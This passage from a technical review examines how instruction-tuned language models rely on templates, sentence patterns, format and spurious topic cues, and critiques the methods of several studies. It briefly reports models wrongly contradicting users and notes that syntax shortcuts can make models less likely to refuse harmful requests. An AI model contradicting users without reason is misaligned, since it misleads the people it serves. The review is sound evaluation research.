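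This is better evidence of a shortcut than Kung and Peng's retraining, since the model is the same each time and the instruction conflicts with the task. T0++ may have recognised a pair of sentences followed by a yes-or-no question and compared the sentences whatever the question was. But on average it did significantly better with suitable templates than with misleading or irrelevant ones, so it didn't ignore the wording completely. The 3-billion-parameter T0 showed no such difference.

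Webson and Pavlick also fine-tuned models on small numbers of entailment pairs. Irrelevant templates worked as well as suitable ones, but changing the answer words had a large effect. With 32 training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller pretrained model, by 22.2 points. Models often did much better with an irrelevant template and the usual answers than with a suitable template and arbitrary answers such as "cat" and "dog". The models were therefore more sensitive to the meaning of the answer words than to the meaning of the question.

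Webson and Pavlick point out that accuracy can't measure understanding directly. A person may understand an instruction but ignore it, or find the task too hard for the instruction to make a difference. They largely rule out the second possibility for the fine-tuned models, because those models learned the task.

### What pretraining may already supply

A model that already understands instructions doesn't need to learn their meaning during tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted. A language model then judged its answers to new instructions against those of a normally tuned version. The response-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won only 2.4% against the same normally tuned version. Because the response-only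 model saw no instructions during tuning, its ability to connect them to responses must have come from pretraining.

To check this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigns the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response written for another instruction. The untuned Llama did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned one for 77.4%. The untuned model could already match responses to instructions but seldom produced them, probably because it assigned higher probability to other continuations. Results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining.

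Less suitable changes to the model also had some effect. After tuning only on mathematics problems, Llama won 23.7% of comparisons and gave non-mathematical answers to most other questions. A version tuned only on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves and won 2.1%. Without any tuning, three handwritten rules raised the base model's win rate to 24.4%. The rules made a response more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

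*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found similar results with newer models. The researchers also added refusals to the training responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The tuned models then refused many unsafe requests while still answering most harmless ones, so they must have been using what the request meant. Training on paired instructions still helped with details. On a benchmark that breaks instructions into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal tuning and 69% after response-only tuning. When asked to put keywords after each question, separated by semicolons, the response-only model put them before the question and used commas.

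Given these results, definitions may have added little to training in Kung and Peng's experiments because the model already knew how to use them. Kung and Peng mention this possibility, but the response-only experiments used models with at least 2 billion parameters, so they don't show that Kung and Peng's 770-million-parameter T5 understood its definitions. Learning the format is also a legitimate part of instruction tuning, since an answer outside the label space is usually useless, but the resulting rise in scores isn't evidence that the model has learned to follow instructions.

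### Current models

Newer experiments do not support the broader claim that instruction-tuned models ignore what instructions mean, although training on damaged instructions can still leave benchmark scores no lower. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 122,806 examples. They damaged the instructions in six ways, most of which deleted, replaced, shuffled or misspelled a quarter of the words. For Llama-3.1-70B, damaging every training instruction changed the BIG-Bench Hard score from 81.8 to 81.7, while damaging every test instruction instead lowered it to 70.1. As with Alpaca, the wording mattered much more at test than in training.

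In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words of each training instruction. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9 after training on intact instructions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the untuned model scored higher than both, at 65.8, and a benchmark on which tuning brings no gain can't show what the tuning taught. Shuffled words also still reveal much of an instruction's meaning.

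Format still distorts scores. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and accepted only the exact label of the right option. Average accuracy was 63.1% when the options were numbered 1 to 4, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. One model, Phi-3 14B, scored 63.6% with numbers and 0% with letters, which can only be a failure of format. When Lim and Lim deleted the instruction to pick an option and give its label, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with numbers and 10.8 with Roman numerals. The question and its options already make the task clear, so the instruction mainly specifies the form of the answer.

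A better test of whether models follow the meaning of an instruction is to give them requests that conflict with their training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 such requests in English and Chinese, including requests for deliberately wrong answers and for code without comments. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the English part, which would not be possible for a model that had learned only the usual form of an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4% overall and 0% on deliberately wrong answers, so habits from training can still override a clear instruction. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the version without reasoning scored 40.3%, so reasoning before answering seems to help.

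When answers are open-ended and there is no label space to learn, a model may instead learn a few ways to organise a response. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) attributes part of the helpfulness of instruction-tuned models to such response templates. When a constraint ruled out the usual template, answer quality fell, and it fell more in models whose ordinary answers were better. A two-pass procedure restored much more complete answers, so the models could still write them.

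The wider dispute is about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches them which formats to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by stating it in terms of how long a program must be to get a given performance from a model. After post-training, much shorter programs could get the same strong performance from SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, which suggests that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) finds changes beyond format. By intervening on models' internal workings at different stages of training, it traces a decline in the quality of their judgements to post-training. The changes involved weights in the early layers and affected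 how the models draw on the text when processing the question.

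## Sentence patterns that stand in for the subject of a question

In the mixture of three tasks, a model could identify the task from its template alone. Shaib and colleagues asked whether grammar can become the same kind of cue. If most questions about countries share one sentence pattern in training, a model may learn to answer that pattern with a country, whatever the words mean.

They call such a pattern a syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in the training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A syntactic template is more abstract than the templates discussed so far, because many different wordings can fit it. A domain is a subject area, such as geography or cuisine.

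The sequence of parts of speech captures grammar only roughly. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares "I ate the mango with a spoon" with a sentence about liking a plot's twist. Both have the same parts of speech in the same order, but the spoon is how the mango was eaten, while the twist is part of the plot. However, most of the sequences in that study had only one structure.

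### Five versions of one question

To find out what a model relies on, Shaib and colleagues write each prompt in five versions:

| Version | Example | Same sequence? | Same meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact (the wording used in training) | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent (random words) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
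| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't going by the meaning of the question. But it may not be going by the grammar either, since it could simply associate Paris with France. Shaib and colleagues therefore test each pair of entities both in-domain, with the pattern that its subject had in training, and cross-domain, with a pattern that belonged to another subject. Each explanation then predicts different scores:

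| Explanation | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learned the task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase, low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| It memorised the entity pairs | High on every version | High on every version |
| It memorised the prompts | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Word shortcut | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and disfluent | Low on every version |
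| Syntax shortcut | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low on every version |

The antonym and disfluent rows of the first table distinguish the two shortcuts. Changing particular words should cause a model that relies on them to fail, but should not affect a model that relies on the sequence.

Shaib and colleagues also define a single score for each domain $d$:

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,M(e \mid p^-) + M(e \mid p^+)\,\big],$$

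where $M$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct entity $e$, $p^-$ is a prompt with its meaning broken and $p^+$ is a prompt with its meaning intact. They state two necessary conditions for a syntax shortcut, which are good performance on $p^+$ and a large gap between the in-domain and cross-domain values of $R$. These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a model with a word shortcut scores 0.9 on $p^+$ and 0.1 on $p^-$ in-domain, and 0.1 on both cross-domain. Its $R$ falls from 1.0 to 0.2, which meets both conditions without any reliance on syntax. The diagnosis needs the separate scores.

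### A training set with one pattern per relation

For a controlled test, the researchers took pairs of entities from TREx, a collection of facts derived from Wikipedia. The pairs cover 17 relations, such as country, occupation and genre, grouped into places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation got its own sequence of parts of speech. For country, the sequence became the template "{subject} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {object}", and the model had to supply the object. The training set had 21,606 examples with 10,225 different subjects.

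They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these data for three epochs. For the cross-domain test, they put a pair from one relation into the pattern of another, for instance a place and its country into the pattern for genre. These are the scores for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already gone through instruction tuning, with the in-domain score first:

| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
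| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Neither scale nor prior instruction tuning removed the effect. The largest model had the largest drop on exact prompts. The base models lost 0.56, 0.45 and 0.57 on these prompts, compared with 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned models. However, larger models handled in-domain paraphrases better.

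The in-domain antonym scores are as high as the synonym scores, which fits a syntax shortcut, but the disfluent scores don't fit one. "{subject} operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under {object}" has the right sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on the sequence alone should have done well on such prompts. All three models got fewer than a quarter of them right. Zewe's account of the study for MIT News overstates these results when it says that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. The question about a clouded Paris is a real example, but it isn't typical.

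The antonym test is also weaker than it looks. In the antonym version of the country prompt, the subject is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" the object. Lacking a detachment is a kind of attachment, so this prompt arguably still describes a connection. It also keeps small words such as "is", "to" and "with", which the disfluent version mostly replaces. The models may have learned a mixture of wording and structure, and the five versions can't separate the two.

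A more basic problem is that all the training patterns mean the same thing. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote them as neutral statements that the subject is related to the object, so that no word would reveal the domain. As a result, the wording of the prompt doesn't specify which relation is meant. Each subject appears in about two examples on average, and when those examples involve different relations, the model can determine which answer to give only from the pattern, which makes the pattern a necessary cue in Joshi and colleagues' terms.

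For example, OLMo-2-7B answered "province" when given Catalonia in a prompt written for the relation "instance of". The test counted this as wrong because the expected answer was Spain. But the prompt said only that Catalonia had a fundamental association with something, and "province" had been the right kind of answer to that pattern in training. The experiment shows that models of this size readily learn to infer a sentence's subject from its form, but not that they favor form over meaning when the words state the question plainly, as in "What food do they eat in Paris?"

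### Tests on FlanV2 tasks

In the second experiment, Shaib and colleagues tested models they had not trained. They took prompts from FlanV2 tasks, mainly Sentiment140 (the sentiment of tweets) and e-SNLI (entailment), and wrote the other four versions of each template. They treated each dataset as a domain. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models known to have been trained on these data.

| | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
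| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sentiment140** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| **e-SNLI** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
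| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.21 |

Most scores are lower cross-domain than in-domain, and Shaib and colleagues conclude from this that large, fully trained models also rely on associations between syntax and domain. Their design doesn't support this conclusion well, mainly because of how they decided what counts as in-domain.

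In the controlled experiment, "in-domain" referred to the training data, but here it depends on whether the model answers correctly. For each example, the researchers tried every exact template, then labeled those that led to a correct answer in-domain and the rest cross-domain. In their illustration, a model has seen five templates in training and answers correctly with three of them, so the other two count as cross-domain even though they were also in training.

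This selection can produce a large drop by itself. Suppose that half of the combinations of tweet and template are easy, and the model gets any version of them right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 30% of the time. Nothing about training or grammar distinguishes the two halves, and the model's errors on different versions are otherwise independent. Sorting by success on the exact version then gives these expected scores on the synonym version:

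$$\text{in-domain: } \frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.9 + 0.3} = 0.75, \qquad \text{cross-domain: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1 + 0.7} \approx 0.38.$$

The drop of about 0.37 is as large as OLMo-2-7B's on Sentiment140. The in-domain group simply contains more of the easy combinations. Shaib and colleagues also left out pairs that the model answered correctly with every template, because these had no cross-domain counterpart, so the test excludes the examples on which the model was most robust. For OLMo-2-7B there was an alternative, because its instruction data are public and anyone can check which templates they contain.

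The samples also seem to have been very small. Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of 1/6, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of 1/9. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit 8 in-domain and 9 cross-domain examples, and GPT-4o's fit 16 and 14. The paper and its appendices give no sample sizes or error bars for these tests. If the inferred sizes are right, GPT-4o's fall from 0.69 to 0.36 on synonyms is a fall from 11 of 16 to 5 of 14. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. For GPT-4o-mini's fall from 8 of 8 to 4 of 9, the chance is about 3%, but that calculation doesn't account for the selection.

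Even at face value, the scores often don't match the pattern expected from a syntax shortcut. OLMo-2-7B did well in-domain on synonyms but poorly on antonyms and very poorly on disfluent prompts, which is closer to the pattern expected from a word shortcut. On e-SNLI, its antonym and disfluent scores are near chance for three labels. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama-4-Maverick's nearly equal scores on e-SNLI as memorisation, but its scores were clearly higher when the meaning was intact, so learning the task would explain them about as well. A disfluent e-SNLI prompt still contains two sentences to compare, and a model may guess the task from these, as T0++ seems to have done in Webson and Pavlick's experiment.

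GPT-4o's results on e-SNLI fit none of the explanations. It scored 0.89 on nonsense prompts but 0.44 on synonym prompts. One possible cause is the scoring, which looked for the correct label in the output. If the synonym prompts led the model to write something like "yes, it follows" instead of "entailment", right answers would have counted as wrong.

Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that associations between sentence patterns and subjects can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

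### Sensitivity to format

A model is sensitive to format if its answers change when the form of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Format sensitivity is much easier to demonstrate than a learned correlation, and it has other possible causes. The new wording may be harder to understand, or the model may give the right answer in a form that the scorer rejects. Demonstrating a learned correlation also requires evidence that the form went with a particular answer or behaviour in training, and that the model's errors favour that answer or behaviour.

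Early estimates of sensitivity to formatting were very high. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which formatting changed accuracy by up to 76 points on some Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

Part of this comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates each. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers instead. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which uses 140,000 answers from four models, finds that differences in accuracy between formats depend strongly on whether a program can extract the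 answer.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found such an error in their own work. Asking small models to reason step by step seemed to reduce their accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 0.71–0.90 to 0.10–0.20. Most of the loss disappeared when they changed only the scorer, which had taken the answer from the start of the output or of its last line.

Scoring isn't the whole explanation. Human raters checked a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because the same template can make some answers wrong and others right.

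Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this directly in four models. The interaction between template and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability in performance on individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. This matters for the FlanV2 tests because a procedure that sorts templates example by example will detect this interaction and label it a difference between domains.

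Some effects of format are large even on average. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text to be classified, away from the final request for an answer. On two tasks with short texts, this lowered the accuracy of all five of their main models by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy in sorting news articles into four topics fell from 75% to 28%, close to guessing. The same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may try to continue a short text instead of classifying it when there is no instruction next to it, but they didn't test this, so the cause of the sensitivity remains open.

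It is unclear whether larger models are less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls with size within a series of models, and that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base versions. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation with size among ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from several developers. Differences between developers may outweigh size in that range. But Sadrieh cites a result in which the spread across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

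Using a language model as the judge avoids rigid matching, but the judge is itself sensitive to prompt wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same evaluation tasks in five wordings. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.40 across wordings, compared with 0.89 when they repeated one prompt unchanged and 0.80 for human annotators given reworded instructions. Agreement was higher for concrete criteria, such as whether the evidence supports an answer, than for the general quality of a dialogue. This doesn't undermine Hua and colleagues' main result, because they gave their judge the correct answers and checked its decisions against human ones.

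Reasoning models seem less sensitive to prompt wording on clear-cut questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt and a prompt that asked for only a letter. No model's scores differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, but scores that close to the maximum leave little room to vary. QwQ-32B is better evidence because it had more room to improve and still scored 93.2%, 93.3% and 93.2%. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, whether or not they reasoned first. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Neither study used prompts that kept their form but lost their meaning,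 so neither tests for a syntax shortcut.

### Tracing an effect of form to the training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that most studies of sensitivity lack. It examines Tulu 3, whose training data are public. The data include tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. The prompts for these tasks use recognisable phrasing, such as "You will be shown" and the heading "Context:", and ask for very short answers.

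The researchers rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tulu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, another developer's model, changed only slightly in response length and accuracy, so the restyled questions were not much harder in themselves. Tulu 3's errors were the kind one would expect from its training data.

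A second case involves mathematics. The prompts in one of Tulu 3's datasets often contain LaTeX, a typesetting code, and 65% of the responses use a Python package for symbolic algebra. The model can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems, the model used the package 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The pattern persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers.

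The closest case to a syntax shortcut is a question of the form "When did X invent Y?" About 250 training examples use this form with false premises, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, and the target response denies the premise. Tulu 3 learned to deny true premises too, responding that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these examples and found that the models denied fewer true facts when the data had fewer false premises or included some true ones. This intervention on the training data shows that the association caused the errors, without requiring a decision about which templates are in-domain. It doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because the questions share the words "when did" and "invent" as well as a structure.

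Using a prompt that matches the training format can also help a model. In *The Price of Format* (2025), models did best on grade-school mathematics and an instruction-following test when the prompt used their fine-tuning format. A simpler prompt worked better on a coding benchmark, so the advantage depends on the task.

Murray and colleagues also looked for similar failures in commercial models, with an automated search for prompts that trigger a given behaviour when it is inappropriate. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The search returned 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 contradicted the user without good reason on 52% of its prompts, GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. The search selected prompts that cause failures, so these figures don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The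 failures mostly persisted after small changes in wording, which suggests that the models were responding to something broader than an exact phrase. Murray and colleagues did not have these models' training data, so they could not trace the failures to their source as they did with Tulu 3.

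## Content that happens to go with a label, tested by reversing the correlation

The topic of a text can mislead a model, just as the form of a prompt can. A model that treats food as a sign of a positive review should do worse on new data without that correlation, but a low score could have many other causes. The new texts may be longer or use unfamiliar words, or the scorer may reject correct answers because of their format.

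A reversed test rules out most of these causes, because its texts come from the same source as the training data, and the task, prompt and scorer don't change. The shortcut also predicts which wrong answers the model will give.

Suppose that there are two labels and that in training the cue goes with one of them without exception. A model follows the cue on a share $s$ of the reviews and judges the rest by their text, with accuracy $a$. On new data with the training correlation (aligned data) the cue is always right, and in the reversed test it is always wrong:

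$$\text{aligned} = s + (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{reversed} = (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{aligned} - \text{reversed} = s.$$

Two models could both score 60% on the reversed test even if only one has learned the shortcut. A model that ignores the cue and classifies reviews poorly might also score 60% on aligned data. A model that follows the cue on 35% of reviews and classifies the rest with 92% accuracy would score 95% on aligned data.

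The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard to read. One can test this with a control model trained without the correlation, since any gap between its two scores must come from the texts. Judging a remedy also requires aligned data, because a model that had learned to do the opposite of what the cue suggests would do very well on the reversed test while still using the cue.

### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

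The best-known reversed test for instruction-tuned models uses restaurant reviews from *CEBaB* (2022). This dataset started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews, which people then edited to change one aspect at a time. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) reports a total of 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers rated the sentiment of each text and labelled its treatment of food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or unknown, so researchers can select reviews by the aspects they mention.

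With sentiment scores from 0 to 4, the design is:

| | Score 3 or 4 | Score 0, 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions ambiance | Training | Reversed test |
| Does not mention ambiance | Reversed test | Training |

The version in Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has 4,038 training examples and 4,279 test examples. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies invariant risk minimisation (a method that looks for rules that hold across several data sources), also reverses its correlations completely at test time.

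In this design, the cue narrows down a review's score but does not determine it. If all five scores are equally common, a model that uses only whether a review mentions ambiance can reach 40% accuracy on aligned data, but its accuracy on the reversed test is 0%. Always giving the same answer yields 20% on both. Accuracy below 20% on the reversed test would therefore be strong evidence of the shortcut, while interpreting a higher accuracy requires a control.

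In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the filtered reviews at least ten times and compared it with a control model trained without the correlation. The correlation substantially lowered accuracy on the reversed test, but most of the loss disappeared when they described the correlation in the training prompt.

Their prompts also listed the aspects each review mentioned, for example "Review categories: food, service", to make the correlation easier to learn. The model could rely on the word "ambiance" appearing in a fixed place instead of recognising the topic in the text. In a second version, Wichers and colleagues used food as the cue and left out the list. Telling the model about the correlation still helped, so the shortcut doesn't seem to depend on the list.

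*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) reports results for a weaker correlation. An ordinary classifier's accuracy was 0.85 on the original CEBaB data and 0.64 when mentions of food correlated with the outcome in training (0.72) but not in deployment. Part of this drop may come from having less data, because the researchers created the correlation by leaving examples out.

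Africa and Mani measured how often a model's answer followed the ambiance pattern on the reversed test. After fine-tuning on half of the training set, and before any remedy, the average was 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. A model that always judged the sentiment correctly would score 0%, while one that picked one of the five scores at random would follow the pattern in 40% of reviews that mention ambiance and 60% of the others. Mistaking a 3 for a 2 in a review that doesn't mention ambiance also counts as following the pattern. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which fine-tuning had failed to produce the shortcut, which raises the average. Without a control, it is unclear how much of the 40.3% comes from the correlation. They used this figure as the baseline for consistency training, which had no systematic effect on the rate.

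The ambiance test also can't distinguish a model that treats any mention of ambiance as positive, which is a shortcut, from one that gives too much weight to the reviewer's opinion of the ambiance, which is a legitimate part of the rating. In training, reviewers who mentioned ambiance liked the restaurant, and most probably liked its ambiance too, so the data encourage both errors. CEBaB's labels make it possible to tell them apart, because only the shortcut would raise the score of a review that complains about the ambiance.

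### When the cue covers only some of the reviews

The ambiance design builds on *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used a milder filter. Among reviews that mention a concept, such as colour in shoe reviews, the filter kept only those with the more common sentiment. It kept reviews of both sentiments when they didn't mention the concept, so the concept's absence gave little information about sentiment. GPT-3.5 identified the concepts for most datasets. In a check on one concept in CEBaB, it agreed with human labels 90.4% of the time.

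Zhou and colleagues tested on data with balanced labels, not reversed ones, and measured reliance on a concept $C$ with

$$\text{Bias}(C) = \Delta_{\text{pos}} - \Delta_{\text{neg}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy on positive texts with the concept minus the accuracy on positive texts without it, and $\Delta_{\text{neg}}$ is the same for negative texts. (With five labels, they average over pairs of labels.) In the earlier example of pizza and praise, the pizza rule gets every positive pizza review right and every other positive review wrong, and does the opposite on negative reviews. Its bias is 200 percentage points, the maximum. The praise rule has a bias of 0.

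These are the results for DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, after training on the original data and then on the filtered data:

| Concept | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoes: colour | 55.5 / 48.2 | 57.2 / 57.6 | 1.4 / 15.0 |
| Shoes: size | 55.9 / 47.8 | 57.9 / 56.8 | 2.1 / −3.8 |
| Shoes: style | 56.1 / 54.9 | 57.2 / 56.4 | 11.6 / 13.7 |
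| Films: acting | 91.2 / 88.7 | 88.5 / 88.9 | 3.7 / 8.7 |
| Films: comedy | 91.9 / 90.5 | 91.6 / 90.6 | 2.5 / 5.1 |
| Films: music | 88.9 / 89.3 | 91.6 / 90.6 | 12.1 / 8.3 |

For colour and size, accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points on reviews that mention the concept and hardly changed on the others. That is good evidence of a shortcut, because a generally worse model would have done worse on both kinds of review. The bias for size is negative, as expected, because the filter kept the negative reviews that mention size.

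The effects on film reviews are small, probably because the text usually makes the sentiment clear. Even when every training review that mentioned acting was positive, the bias was under 9 points out of a possible 200. For music, the bias was lower after filtering than before. A model therefore doesn't necessarily rely much on a perfect correlation between a topic and a label.

### Training on preferences, and habits that do no harm

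Shuieh and colleagues put their artifacts in the responses instead of the input. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label marking each response as good or bad.

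There were two kinds of artifact. With "feature ambiguity", good responses share an irrelevant feature that the bad ones lack, such as a date. With "distributional narrowness", the training data cover only a small part of the task, for example only sums whose answers lie between 1 and 5. These are the accuracies, averaged over the three models, with the artifact in 10% and then 90% of the training data:

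| Task and artifact | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Mathematics: irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Questions on a passage: irrelevant word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
| Questions on a passage: date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Questions on a passage: answer never near the start | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
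| Questions on a passage: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |
| Instructions: word limit and fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Instructions: banned word and fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 11.9 → 13.3 |

Accuracy fell in 12 of the 27 comparisons, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 2. Only four of the falls exceeded 5 points, three of them in supervised fine-tuning. The largest rise was also in supervised fine-tuning, where all three models did better on mathematics after training mostly on problems with small answers.

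The tests covered a wider range of examples than the training data but did not reverse the correlation, so they don't show that the models usually resisted the artifacts. A model that had learned to put a date in every answer would still be marked correct if the rest of the answer was right. In the last two rows, accuracy was so low at 10% that it could hardly fall. The large drops came where the habit itself makes answers wrong, most clearly when a model learns to reply "no answer" to everything.

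Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training is more robust in mathematics and supervised fine-tuning is better for questions about a passage. But the three methods already differed by more than 20 points in mathematics when only 10% of the data had the artifact. Supervised fine-tuning also used three passes through the data, compared with one for the other methods, and a learning rate four to seven times as high, so it may simply have changed the models more. It never shows the model a rejected response, so it can teach the model to include a date but not that dates distinguish good answers from bad ones.

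### Finding shortcuts that nobody specified

All these tests require a researcher to choose the cue in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the choice for text classifiers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short Python rule that is either true or false of any text, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation".
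2. The program runs the rules on the training data and keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It then looks at examples in which the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier wrongly gives the associated label there unusually often, the pattern stays on the list.
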